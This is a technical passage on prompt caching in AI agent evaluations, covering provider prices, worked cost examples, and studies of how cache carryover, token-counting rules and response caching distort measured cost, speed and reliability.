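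Providers save cache entries only at certain points in the prompt, called breakpoints, so requests that begin with the same text can still fail to reuse it. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, describes requests that shared up to 45,000 tokens but ended with different questions. None of them reused anything, and OpenAI charged for writing the whole prompt to the cache each time. According to OpenAI's guide, newer models by default save an entry that ends after the latest message, so a request with a different message has no matching entry. Evaluations have the same pattern, since trials of different tasks share their instructions but differ in the customer's first message. Marking a breakpoint where the shared text ends lets later requests reuse that text.

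### Current rules and prices

The rules below come from Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and the corresponding pages from OpenAI, Google Cloud and Google, as they stood in late 2026. Prices are relative to each model's normal input price.

| | Claude models | GPT-5.6 and later | Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How caching starts | On request | Automatically | Automatically |
| Shortest prompt covered | 512 to 4,096 tokens, by model | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 or 4,096 tokens for most listed models |
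| Lifetime | 5 minutes or 1 hour | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours | Up to 24 hours, usually less |
| Write price | 1.25× or, for 1 hour, 2× | 1.25× or, for 12 hours, 2.5× | 1× |
| Read price | 0.1×, 0.05× or 0.025×, by model | 0.1× or 0.05×, by model | 0.1× |

Google also offers caching on request, which guarantees the discount but adds a storage charge. DeepSeek caches input automatically, and its *Models & Pricing* lists cached input at about 3% of the normal price.

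OpenAI charges for cache writes on GPT-5.6 and later models, so its earlier guide, which describes caching as free of extra fees, is out of date for those models. One reuse is enough to recover the charge. OpenAI calculates that writing a passage to the cache and reading it once costs 1.35 times its normal price, compared with 2 times for processing it twice. Caches with longer lifetimes need a second reuse to save money, because a one-hour write and one read on a typical Claude model cost 2.1 times the normal price.

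### A 30-step run

Suppose a coding agent takes 30 steps to repair the shop's refund software. Its tool descriptions and instructions come to 10,000 tokens, and each step adds 2,000. The first request has 10,000 tokens, the last has 68,000, and all 30 add up to 1.17 million. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's price of $3 per million input tokens, the run's input costs $3.51 without caching.

With caching, the harness writes each token to the cache once and reads it at every later step. Writing 68,000 tokens at $3.75 per million and reading the other 1,102,000 at $0.30 per million costs $0.59, which is 83% less than the input would cost without caching. If the harness caches only the fixed prompt, the input costs $2.73, because the 870,000 tokens of resent history are still billed at full price.

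If a slow test suite delays the 20th request beyond the cache's lifetime, the harness has to write 46,000 old tokens to the cache again instead of reading them, which adds $0.16.

Newer models have different prices. The next table applies the prices from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to the same token counts.

| Model | No caching | Everything cached | Only the fixed prompt cached | Added by one expiry at step 20 |
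|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.51 | $0.59 | $2.73 | $0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.34 | $0.28 | $1.79 | $0.11 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9.36 | $0.90 | $7.12 | $0.45 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $9.36 | $1.12 | $7.18 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.88 | $0.13 | $0.68 | $0.03 |

Models split text into tokens differently and take different numbers of steps, so these figures do not show which model would be cheapest for the job. Gemini 3.8 Flash's prices will double on 1 January 2027.

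Caching does not discount output tokens, which are billed on top of the input. If Sonnet 4.6 wrote 400 of the 2,000 tokens at each step, its output would cost $0.18, and the saving on the whole bill would fall from 83% to 79%.

### The PwC study

In the example, caching the history matters far more than caching the fixed prompt. The best-known experiment on the subject, *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict this. The study, from the consulting firm PwC, gave agents a web search tool, a 10,000-token fixed prompt and questions from DeepResearch Bench, a set of PhD-level research tasks. It tested four models under four conditions, with 40 sessions for each combination of model and condition.

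The researchers inserted random identifiers into the prompt to control what the provider could reuse. An identifier at the very start prevented all caching, and one after the fixed prompt limited caching to that prompt. The remaining conditions cached either everything or everything except tool results. Costs fell by 41–80% in the condition they reported as best for each model.

| Model | Cost saving, everything cached | Cost saving, fixed prompt only | Shorter wait for first token, everything cached | Shorter wait for first token, fixed prompt only |
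|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.3% | 81.4% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 78.5% | 21.8% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3% | 41.4% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 45.9% | −8.8% | 30.9% |

Savings differed between models partly because the discounts on cached input differed. GPT-4o's cached input cost half the normal price, so its saving could not have exceeded 50%. Gemini's discount was 90%, so its smaller saving probably came from more frequent cache misses, a larger share of spending on output, or both.

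Caching only the fixed prompt worked well because that prompt made up most of the bill. Reading it from Claude Sonnet 4.5's cache cost 10% of the normal price, and Lumer and colleagues recorded the initial writes separately. A 78.5% saving therefore implies that the fixed prompt was about 87% of the uncached bill (0.785 ÷ 0.9). In the 30-step example, by contrast, the fixed prompt is 26% of the input.

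The sessions also seem to have been short, at least in a side experiment that varied the length of the fixed prompt. Sending a 50,000-token prompt to Sonnet 4.5 once costs $0.15, and the median uncached session with such a prompt cost $0.667, so it could have included at most about four requests. In another side experiment, the percentage saved changed little as the number of tool calls varied from 3 to 50. With fixed-prompt caching, this is possible only if the tool results were short or the agents made many calls in one step.

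Within a run, the harness resends each tool result at every later step, so caching a result recovers the cost of writing it to the cache after one more step. Lumer and colleagues recommend caching the stable system prompt and leaving out tool results, which differ from session to session. This makes sense for text that no later request will repeat, but in the 30-step example, a team that did this would pay more than four times as much for input as one that cached everything. The study's result applies to agents with a long fixed prompt and little history, not to long-running agents in general.

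Caching had a less consistent effect on speed. The study's abstract reports that the wait for the first token fell by 13–31%, but the results include a fall of only 6% for Gemini. GPT-4o became 8.8% slower when everything was cached, which Lumer and colleagues attribute to writing tool results to the cache. But in their control test, which used 500-token prompts that were too short for caching, three models appeared to slow down by 10–18%, so a difference of 8.8% could easily be noise.

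Caching shortens the wait before the model starts to answer, especially for long prompts. In about 2,300 test requests by OpenAI, it cut this wait by 7% for prompts of 1,024 tokens and by 67% for those above 150,000. Caching does not speed up the rest of the answer or the agent's tools.

### Longer runs

The evidence from coding agents fits the 30-step example better. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on every task in SWE-bench Verified, with a harness that resends the history unchanged. In their breakdown of Claude Sonnet 4.5's costs, cache reads were the largest category in every phase of the work, although an output token costs 50 times as much as a cached one. This follows from the formula for input tokens: in the example, reads make up 56% of the cached input bill after 30 steps and would make up 71% after 60.

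Even when the cache works perfectly, the cost of a run is hard to predict. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs at the same task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The expensive runs more often opened and edited the same files repeatedly, and accuracy did not improve beyond a moderate cost. One trial is therefore a poor basis for a cost estimate.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes a much heavier workload at the electronics manufacturer Pegatron. One developer used the coding agent Claude Code for 28 days and sent 31,901 requests containing 15.31 billion prompt tokens. Cache reads made up 99.3% of those tokens, and caching reduced the cost by 88.6%. At the prices in the paper, that is about $8,800 instead of $77,000.

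Few evaluations will reach a 99.3% hit rate. The developer's requests averaged 480,000 tokens, and the agent read each cached token about 140 times. In the 30-step example, the agent reads each one about 16 times, and cache reads make up 94% of the input. The Pegatron figures also come from one person's daily work, where the agent did not have to start afresh for each trial. Peng and colleagues report a lower hit rate, 86.4%, for a model on the company's own servers. The agent, model and way of counting tokens were also different in that period, so the gap does not show that private servers cache less effectively.

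*Prompt Caching with Deep Agents* (Olsen, 2026) reports that when the software company LangChain ran an actual evaluation suite, caching cut token costs by 77% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 80% for GPT-5.4 mini and 49% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. LangChain was promoting its own agent harness, but its figures are close to PwC's, including the smaller saving for Gemini.

### What breaks the cache in an evaluation

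Most cache misses come from small changes that the harness makes near the start of the prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI describe similar causes.

| Cause | How it can happen in an evaluation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The harness puts the current time at the top of the instructions | Move it to the end, or to metadata that the model does not read |
| Random identifier | The instructions mention a trial number or a temporary folder | Use the same folder name in every container and log the trial number elsewhere |
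| Changing tool list | The harness adds, removes or reorders tools between steps | Keep the list fixed |
| Rewritten history | The harness summarises old messages or deletes tool results | Add new messages at the end, and summarise seldom |
| Changed settings | The harness raises the model's reasoning effort partway through | Keep the settings constant within a trial |
| Long wait | A build or test suite outlasts the cache | Choose a longer lifetime |

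Changing the tool list is especially expensive because tool descriptions come before the instructions and the conversation, so the harness loses the entire cache. On OpenAI's models, a harness can avoid this by keeping the full list and restricting which tools the model may call. On Claude models, changing the tool choice setting preserves the cached tools and instructions but not the conversation. Anthropic warns that a harness can also lose cached content by accident, because some programming languages, including Swift and Go, can write the fields of a tool call in a different order each time.

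When an agent's history is summarised, the cache can't be reused from the first changed token onwards. Summarising may still save money because later requests are shorter, so the total bill is a better guide to whether it helps than the cache hit rate.

For Claude models, the cache's five-minute lifetime runs from the start of a request, so an answer that takes four minutes leaves one minute for the tool call. A team could pay for a one-hour lifetime. In the 30-step example with Sonnet 4.6, this adds $0.15 to the run, about the same as one expiry at step 20, so it is worthwhile if runs often include more than one wait long enough for the cache to expire. A cheaper option is to resend the previous request during the wait and ask for no output, which should restart the five minutes for the price of a cache read, about $0.01.

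A harness can detect cache misses from the token counts in each response. From the second step on, the number of tokens read from the cache should be close to the length of the previous request. A zero means that something has changed, the entry has expired, or the prompt was too short to cache, which produces no error on Claude models. The "input_tokens" field in Anthropic's responses leaves out cache reads and writes, so a harness that records only this field could log a request of 100,050 tokens as 50.

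### Sharing a prefix between trials

Trials can also share the cached text of their fixed prompts. This works best when the prompt starts with the tool descriptions and general instructions, followed by any long reference material such as the refund policy, then the task, and finally anything specific to the trial. A cache breakpoint belongs at the end of the shared text. Repeated trials of the same task can share the task description too.

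Trials that all start at once cannot share a newly cached prompt, because a Claude cache entry becomes available only when the first response begins. A developer who starts twenty trials together may pay to write the same prompt to the cache twenty times. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let the developer first send a request that fills the cache without generating an answer, and then start the trials together. The trials must use the same model and settings as that request and, on Anthropic's own service, the same workspace, since workspaces do not share caches.

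Evaluations that send many requests a minute may still miss the cache. OpenAI keeps cached data on individual machines and may send some requests to other machines when traffic exceeds 15 requests a minute. Cached tokens also count towards OpenAI's rate limits but not Anthropic's, which leaves room for more parallel trials on Anthropic's models.

Sharing the cached 10,000-token prompt between trials saves about 3.5 cents per trial at Sonnet 4.6's prices. That is only 6% of the 30-step run's $0.59 cost, but the saving matters more for short tasks. A six-step kettle refund with the same fixed prompt would cost about 10 cents with its own cache and 6 cents with a shared one. Neither saving justifies a worse experimental design. Spreading trials over several days, for example, adds at most one write of the fixed prompt per trial and leaves caching within each trial intact. Sharing a cache between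 systems under comparison can also distort their measured costs, as the next section explains.

Model graders benefit from the same ordering. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the judge's prompt starts with the rubric and sample verdicts, followed by a cache breakpoint and then the conversation to grade. One deployment built this way had a cache hit rate of about 70%.

Putting the transcript before the criterion is cheaper when several judges grade the same long transcript on different criteria. Suppose four judges read a 68,000-token transcript with Sonnet 4.6. If each prompt begins with a different criterion, the transcript costs $0.82 in total. If the transcript comes first and the other judges wait until the first begins to answer, it costs $0.32. Since the order of a prompt can affect a judge's verdicts, the team should check the reordered prompts against its expert labels before switching.

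## How prompt caching distorts comparisons

A fresh container gives each trial clean files and a clean database, but it doesn't clear the prompt cache, which is stored on the model provider's servers. If two agents use the same model and start with the same instructions, the one that runs second may read text that the first paid to store. This cache carryover lowers the second agent's measured cost and delay without making the agent any better.

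### A head start for the second agent

Suppose a team compares two versions of its refund agent that share their tools and instructions and differ only in how they shorten tool results. It starts 50 trials of version A at once, then 50 trials of version B as soon as A has finished. Each trial takes six steps, with a fixed prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 more at each step. All of A's trials begin before the provider has stored the prompt, so each pays to write it. All of B's find it in the cache. At Anthropic's prices, the input for one trial costs:

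| Model | Version A, empty cache | Version B, filled cache | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.6 cents | 6.2 cents | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 cents | 3.3 cents | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 21.4 cents | 11.6 cents | 46% |

Both versions did the same amount of work. The distortion is larger on the newer models because their cache reads are cheaper relative to cache writes. Output tokens reduce the distortion. If Sonnet 4.6 generates 400 tokens at each step, the apparent saving on the whole bill is 26%. Longer runs also reduce it.

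The effect on delay is mostly limited to the first request, because from the second step on each trial reads its own cache. If Sonnet 4.6 takes two seconds to start answering with an empty cache, and a filled one cuts that by 23% (roughly what Lumer and colleagues measured for Sonnet 4.5), version B starts after about 1.5 seconds. Half a second hardly matters over a whole trial, but it would look like a real improvement to a team that reports the time to the first reply. Long prompts can produce bigger gaps. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports reductions of up to 80%, which would cut a ten-second wait to two seconds.

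Carryover can also occur when trials run one at a time. If each task has its own long document, the first agent to attempt a task pays to store the document in the cache, and the next agent pays a lower price to read it from there.

Outside traffic can cause the opposite problem. Suppose version A already serves customers from the account that runs the evaluation, so its prompt is nearly always in the cache. Version B has one reworded tool description, so it cannot use that cache. B's early trials start with an empty cache and look expensive, although B would cost about the same as A once it served customers too.

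### The PointFive experiment

In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) of the company PointFive looked for carryover in an experiment they had designed to test whether tools that shorten what a coding agent reads also lower its bill. They compared plain Claude Code with three such tools on 103 tasks from seven code repositories. For each combination of task, model and reasoning effort, they ran all four arms in random order from identical fresh copies of the code. They made 2,908 runs on three Claude models and kept 712 per arm for the analysis.

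| Arm | What it changes | Runs passed | Cost compared with plain Claude Code (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Nothing | 96.2% | |
| RTK | Shortens command output by fixed rules | 96.4% | −2.7% (−5.6 to −0.1) |
| RTK-ML | Also ranks and condenses search results | 97.5% | +6.8% (+2.8 to +11.3) |
| Headroom | Rewrites requests on their way to the provider | 97.8% | +48.4% (+42.3 to +55.0) |

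RTK-ML removed an estimated 38.4% of tool-output tokens, yet its runs cost 6.8% more. Cache writes (44%) and cache reads (35%) made up about 80% of the total cost, and most of the cached text was Claude Code's own instructions and tool descriptions, which RTK-ML could not remove. By Weinberger and Hozez's estimate, tool output caused only 3.3% of the cost, so removing 38.4% of it could save about 1.3%. Agents with RTK-ML also took slightly more turns (4.69 on average, against 4.46), and every extra turn resends the whole conversation. They spent less on searching but more on diagnosis and testing afterwards.

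The experiment is good evidence that the number of tokens removed does not predict the bill, but it is weaker evidence about compression in general. On the smallest model, 87 of 100 tasks had almost no reduction in tool output, so a few tasks accounted for nearly all of the 38.4%. The runs were also short. In 41 interactive developer sessions, the text such tools could shorten made up roughly 30% of the modelled cost, compared with 6% in the benchmark.

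The result for Headroom did not hold in another agent harness. On 40 tasks in OpenAI's Codex, Headroom was 12.5% cheaper than the plain harness but took more than three times as long. Weinberger and Hozez calculated the Codex costs from token counts, while the Claude Code costs are actual charges.

#### What they found about carryover

A difference of 6.8% is small enough for carryover to matter. The median gap between consecutive runs of the same task was 10.8 seconds, and every gap was shorter than the cache's five-minute lifetime. Runs started with some text already in the cache. In the plain arm, the first request read an average of 14,400 to 23,200 cached tokens, depending on the model. Anthropic never shares caches between organisations, so earlier requests from PointFive's own account had presumably stored those tokens. In a run of average size, writing even 14,400 tokens to the cache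 instead of reading them would have added about 60% to the input bill.

If all four arms benefited equally, the comparison would still be fair. Weinberger and Hozez made three checks:

- Each arm had 712 runs, and so did each position in the order. The number of times an arm ran in a given position varied from 147 to 221, where perfect balance would have been 178.
- They compared each tool's extra cost when it ran before plain Claude Code with its extra cost when it ran after. None of the three differences was distinguishable from chance.
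- Later runs wrote 3.7% more tokens to the cache than the first run of each group. Carryover should have made them write fewer.

They found no sign of an order effect but do not claim to have excluded one. RTK-ML cost 11.5% more than plain Claude Code when it ran first and 4.0% more when it ran later, as carryover would predict. The interval for that difference runs from −2 to +18 percentage points, so it does not rule out an order effect larger than the 6.8% result itself. The other two tools tended in the opposite direction, which makes a general order effect less likely.

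Randomizing the run order keeps the averages comparable as long as each arm benefits equally from text cached by earlier runs. A tool that changed the start of the prompt could reuse less of the text cached by other arms, so it would be at a disadvantage wherever it ran in the order. Weinberger and Hozez could not inspect Headroom's internals, so their study does not establish whether this contributed to its 48% higher cost.

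### Remedies for carryover

| Remedy | Effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random or alternating order | Spreads the advantage over both agents | Does not help if one agent shares less text |
| Unique marker at the start of the prompt | Every trial starts with an empty cache | Costs more, and the model reads the marker |
| Waiting until the cache expires | Each agent starts with an empty cache | Slow, and the expiry time is uncertain |
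| Filling the cache for every arm | Every trial starts with a filled cache | Covers only text known in advance |

Randomizing which agent goes first adds no expense, but it leaves noise in the cost comparison. Suppose the second trial on each task is always 36% cheaper, as in the Sonnet 4.6 example, and a coin flip decides which agent goes first on each of 20 tasks. The measured costs of two identical agents would then typically differ by about 10%, because one would happen to go second more often. Having each agent go first on exactly ten tasks removes this noise.

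A marker, such as a random identifier, has to stay the same throughout a trial and differ between trials. If it changes with every request, the agent also loses the cache it built earlier in the trial. On Claude models, a marker in the instructions may not be early enough. Tool descriptions come before the instructions, so trials can still share the cached descriptions if the harness has placed a cache breakpoint after them.

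Two providers offer ways to separate caches without adding text. OpenAI accepts a "prompt_cache_key" with each request. On GPT-5.6 and later models, requests with different keys have separate cache accounts even when their text is identical, so giving each trial its own key has the same effect as adding a marker. On Anthropic's own service, a team can give each agent its own workspace, which prevents agents from sharing a cache but still lets trials of the same agent share one. This does not work for Claude models on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, where all workspaces in an organisation share a cache.

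Waiting for cache entries to expire may not clear them, because the published lifetimes are minimums. Anthropic deletes entries "promptly, though not immediately" after they expire. OpenAI may keep them beyond the lifetime the developer chose, and gives developers no way to clear them. Lumer and colleagues waited more than 24 hours between conditions, which was long enough but meant that each condition ran on a different day. Server load can change from day to day, which introduces another source of error into measurements of delay.

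A harness that fills the cache in advance should record the cost of that first write separately, as Lumer and colleagues did. Otherwise nobody can work out the cost of a single run that starts with an empty cache.

Whether to run trials with an empty or a filled cache depends on how people will use the agent. A busy shop's support agent handles a message every few seconds, so its prompt is nearly always in the cache and trials with a filled cache give a more realistic cost. An agent that runs once a night will start with an empty cache. A team that has saved the token counts for every request can calculate both costs by pricing the tokens read in a trial's first request at the write price for an empty cache or the read price for a filled one. This method can't correct the measured delay.

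### How counting rules change the ranking

Even without carryover, two reports on the same runs can rank agents differently if they count cached tokens differently. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up scientific programs, sets out three rules, which count a cached token as a full token, a tenth of one or nothing. All three count new input and output tokens in full.

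The rule for counting cached tokens made a large difference in a comparison of two agent harnesses, OpenHands and Claude Code, on 20 tasks with the model Qwen3.8-27B. When cached tokens counted in full, Claude Code used 2.34 times as many tokens as OpenHands. When they were excluded, OpenHands used 1.04 times as many as Claude Code, a difference within the noise. The rule matters because each extra turn resends earlier text, which only some rules count.

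In a hypothetical example, prompt caching reverses the cost ranking of two agents. Agent A takes many small steps, so it resends its history often. Agent B takes fewer steps but opens whole files, so it reads more new text.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 60,000 | 110,000 | |
| Cached input tokens | 1,800,000 | 1,000,000 | |
| Output tokens | 10,000 | 10,000 | |
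| Total, cached tokens in full | 1,870,000 | 1,120,000 | B |
| Total, cached tokens at a tenth | 250,000 | 220,000 | B |
| Total, cached tokens at nothing | 70,000 | 120,000 | A |
| Bill, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.92 | $0.86 | B |
| Bill, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.43 | $0.48 | A |
| Bill, Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.36 | $1.70 | A |

Actual prices differ from all three rules, and the discount on cached tokens varies from model to model. Moving two agents to a newer model can therefore reverse their ranking by cost, even if their token counts don't change.

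Budanaz and colleagues also assume that every repeated token came from the cache, which underestimates the cost of a harness that keeps breaking its cache. Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) show how much breaking the cache can add to costs in *Beyond Token Savings*, which tested ways of shortening an agent's history in nearly 35,000 runs. Two of the methods delete old tool results, one whenever the history passes a set length and the other after every step. With the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens and solved similar shares of tasks (53.7% and 51.3%). The first cost 71% as much as leaving the history alone and the second 95%, because rewriting the history at every step leaves less of it reusable. These costs are estimates that price cached tokens at a tenth of the uncached price.

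The counting rule matters less when differences in use are very large. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* that raw tokens and billed credits ranked engineers at the software company JetBrains almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). But an engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as one at the 10th, and agents in an evaluation usually differ much less.

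A useful cost report therefore gives enough detail for readers to apply their own rule:

- new input, cache writes, cache reads and output tokens, each as a separate count;
- the provider's actual charge, with the date and the prices that applied;
- the cache lifetime, and whether trials began with an empty or a filled cache;
- the order in which the agents ran and the time between their trials.

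Weinberger and Hozez would also report the success rate and the number of turns and tool calls. The actual charge belongs in the report too, because multiplying prices by token counts left 8.7% of their total bill unexplained. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the unexplained share rose from 11% to 18% as they raised the reasoning effort, which suggests that the reported output count left out hidden reasoning that Anthropic charged for. With Claude Sonnet 5, the calculation matched the bill almost exactly, so the same usage field may cover different things for different models.

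### Whether caching changes the answers

Anthropic says that a response is "identical to what you would get if prompt caching were not used". OpenAI makes the weaker statement that caching does not change how the model generates output.

With exact arithmetic, prompt caching could not affect the answer, because it only reuses earlier computation. But computers round their results, so the total of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Budanaz and colleagues allow for these differences when they check whether an agent's faster program still gives correct results. A server that processes 10,000 tokens together may group its sums differently from one that loads 9,800 tokens from a cache and processes the other 200. The last digits could then differ, and occasionally the model would choose a different word.

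Bjarnason and colleagues saw at temperature zero that one different word can change the steps an agent takes afterwards. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, 20 runs of one model on one task at temperature zero produced programs between 1.8 and 11 times as fast as the baseline. Neither study varied caching, so neither shows that it contributed to the variation.

The direct test is to run the same agents with and without caching and compare their scores. Lumer and colleagues ran agents under both conditions but measured only cost and delay. Weinberger and Hozez found no link between a run's position in the order and its success, but all their runs used caching, so neither study measured the effect of caching on agent scores. If there is an effect from rounding, there is no reason to expect it to favour either condition, so it should add a little noise rather than bias. To run the test, a team can switch caching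 off by leaving out the cache setting on Claude models, or by choosing explicit mode without breakpoints on GPT-5.6 and later. But even 200 tasks with five trials each would reliably detect only a difference of about six points or more.

Caching can more easily change a score when trials have a cost or time limit. Suppose the harness stops any trial whose input has cost more than 9 cents. In the Sonnet 4.6 example, a trial with an empty cache has cost 8.3 cents after five steps and exceeds the limit on the sixth, so the agent fails just before it would have finished. With a filled cache, the same agent finishes for 6.2 cents and passes. A time limit can have a similar effect when prompts are long. Budanaz and colleagues limit tokens instead and count cached ones in full, so the allowance is the same whatever the cache contains.

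### Response caching

Response caching, unlike prompt caching, stores the model's whole answer and returns it when the same request comes again, instead of having the model generate a new one. This saves money while a developer is debugging a harness or rerunning an evaluation that crashed halfway, but it can ruin repeated trials, which need a fresh answer each time.

Suppose an agent passes a task 60% of the time. Five independent trials would all pass about 8% of the time. If the harness runs the first trial and replays its answers in the other four, all five pass 60% of the time, and the agent looks far more reliable than it is. The replayed trials also appear to cost nothing and finish almost instantly, which lowers the average cost and delay.

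Agent trials may be only partly copied. The harness can replay a cached answer only while the whole request matches, so after a tool result that contains the current time, the model generates new text. The trials then share their opening steps but differ later, which makes them harder to recognise as copies. They still provide less information than independent trials.

A harness can prevent this by including the trial number in the key under which it stores each answer. Inspect's response cache is off by default. When a user turns it on, it stores answers separately for each repetition of a task (an "epoch"), so five epochs still produce five separate samples. Users can switch off this separation, which makes sense for calls that are not part of what the evaluation measures. If a user runs the whole evaluation again with the cache on, the first epoch of the new run matches the first epoch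 of the old one. Until the stored answers expire, the second run therefore mostly repeats the first and can't be used to measure how much scores vary.

A response cache can also make an erratic judge look consistent. If a team grades each transcript five times to measure the judge's consistency, the cache will return the first verdict the other four times.

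## What evaluations cost and how to spend less

Prompt caching lowers only the price of model calls, which may be a minor part of the bill for a small evaluation. People also have to write the tasks, fix the faulty ones and read transcripts, and every trial needs a machine and a grader.

### The parts of the bill

Let *T* be the cost of writing and repairing one task, *R* the cost of one trial, and *H* the cost of human review for each version of the agent. *R* covers the agent's model calls, the machine and the grading. Testing *v* versions on *n* tasks, with *m* trials per task, then costs

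*nT* + *v*(*nmR* + *H*)

Suppose a team tests a coding agent on 50 tasks with four trials each. Each trial resembles the 30-step run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs $0.77 with caching ($0.59 for input and $0.18 for output). Four model judges read each transcript, for a combined $0.32 per trial. The other figures are assumptions, although the share of tasks needing repair is close to that in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

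| Part | Calculation | First version | Each later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | 50 × $100 | $5,000 | |
| Repairing tasks | 15 × $50 | $750 | |
| Agent's model calls | 200 × $0.77 | $154 | $154 |
| Machines | 200 × $0.10 | $20 | $20 |
| Model graders | 200 × $0.32 | $64 | $64 |
| Reading one transcript per task | 50 × $10 | $500 | $500 |
| Total | | $6,488 | $738 |

Human work accounts for 96% of the first bill and 68% of each later one. Running four trials per task instead of one adds $179 per version, so this team would save little by running fewer trials.

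With an expensive agent, model calls can cost more than everything else in the evaluation. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found that the cost per task on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified ranged from $0.08 to $32, with a median of $3.26. At $32 per trial, the agent's calls in the 200 trials would cost $6,400 per version, three-quarters of it for repeats.

### What large evaluations have cost

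The Holistic Agent Leaderboard provides unusually detailed cost records. Kapoor and colleagues built software that accepts any agent with a simple Python interface, runs trials on hundreds of virtual machines at once, and logs the tokens and price of every model call. Running trials in parallel cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. The 21,730 trials, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The average cost of running one agent on a benchmark ranged from $13 for ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) to $452 for Online Mind2Web (web browsing).

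Some published costs leave out cache discounts. SWE-Agent, one of the coding harnesses, used prompt caching, but Kapoor and colleagues counted all its tokens at full price. They list this as a limitation and do not mention the same problem for other harnesses. Caching often cuts an agent's bill by half or more, so SWE-Agent's real costs were probably well below the published ones.

Cost also limited what the leaderboard could measure. Most combinations of model, harness and benchmark ran only once, so there was no way to estimate how much their scores would vary between runs. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected that evaluation to cost about $20,000. They also lost about $1,000 on τ-bench runs they discarded after finding test tasks in the agent's prompt.

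Long research tasks cost far more. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article published on the AI platform Hugging Face, estimates that running OpenAI's o1 model on PaperBench costs about $400 in model calls for each of the 20 papers the agent tries to replicate, or $8,000 in total. Grading is also expensive, because each of the judge's thousands of requests includes the paper, the full rubric and up to ten of the agent's files. *PaperBench* (2025) puts the cost of grading at about $66 per paper with o3-mini as the judge, or $1,320 for all 20. Model calls, grading and machine time together cost about $9,500. With o1 as the judge, grading would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, about twice as much as the agent's model calls.

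PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of PaperBench, doesn't run the agent's code. This roughly halves the cost of the agent's work and reduces the cost of grading to about $10 per paper. However, it can't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

A run's cost depends on the average price of its tokens as well as their number. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on Terminal-Bench 4.0, far more than Claude Opus 5, so its run was cheaper only if its tokens cost, on average, less than 30% as much as Opus 5's. That many input tokens would cost about $43,000 at Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices without caching, or about $5,200 with as much caching as in the 30-step example.

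### How the agent harness affects cost

The same model can cost much more to run in one agent harness than in another. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 with the Browser-Use harness and reached 40% accuracy, while with SeeAct it cost $246 and reached 37%. The Hugging Face article also describes Exgentic, a $22,000 test of agent configurations in which costs on identical tasks varied 33-fold. It attributes the variation mainly to the choice of harness.

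Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report a 40-fold difference between harnesses in tokens used per solved task. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and divided all tokens used, including those from failed trials, by the number of tasks solved. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, the Goose harness used 28,142 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used 1,147,740, although their pass rates were 48% and 50%.

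The harnesses counted tokens differently, which may explain much of the gap. Goose's total averages about 750 tokens per turn, compared with 26,000 for OpenCode. An agent that resends its instructions and history every turn would be unlikely to use so few, so Goose's total probably leaves out most of the repeated text. Vats and Golev list token accounting among the likely causes of the 40-fold gap but still treat the gap as robust. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands is more reliable because both totals include cached tokens. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands with one model and 1.8 times as many with the other, at identical pass rates.

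Liu and Han (2026) avoided this problem in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by pricing cached input, new input and output separately. They tested seven models in three harnesses and calculated costs for five of them. The table gives the average cost per trial for four models on 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, in their first runs.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
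|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | ¥1.81 | ¥0.97 | ¥0.56 | 3.2 |
| HY4-Preview | ¥2.86 | ¥4.13 | ¥2.41 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ¥0.98 | ¥1.02 | ¥0.66 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 | 1.1 |

These differences come from the length of the fixed prompt, how much history the harness keeps, and how many steps the model takes. Claude Code's fixed prompt has 16,600 tokens and mini-SWE-agent's has only 800, but mini-SWE-agent used more tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code. A team therefore can't tell which harness will be cheapest from prompt length or from tests with another model.

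Spending more rarely improved results. Liu and Han reran the same configurations and found that changing the harness changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, the same share as repeating the run. OpenCode was an exception, trailing the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and leading mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with another.

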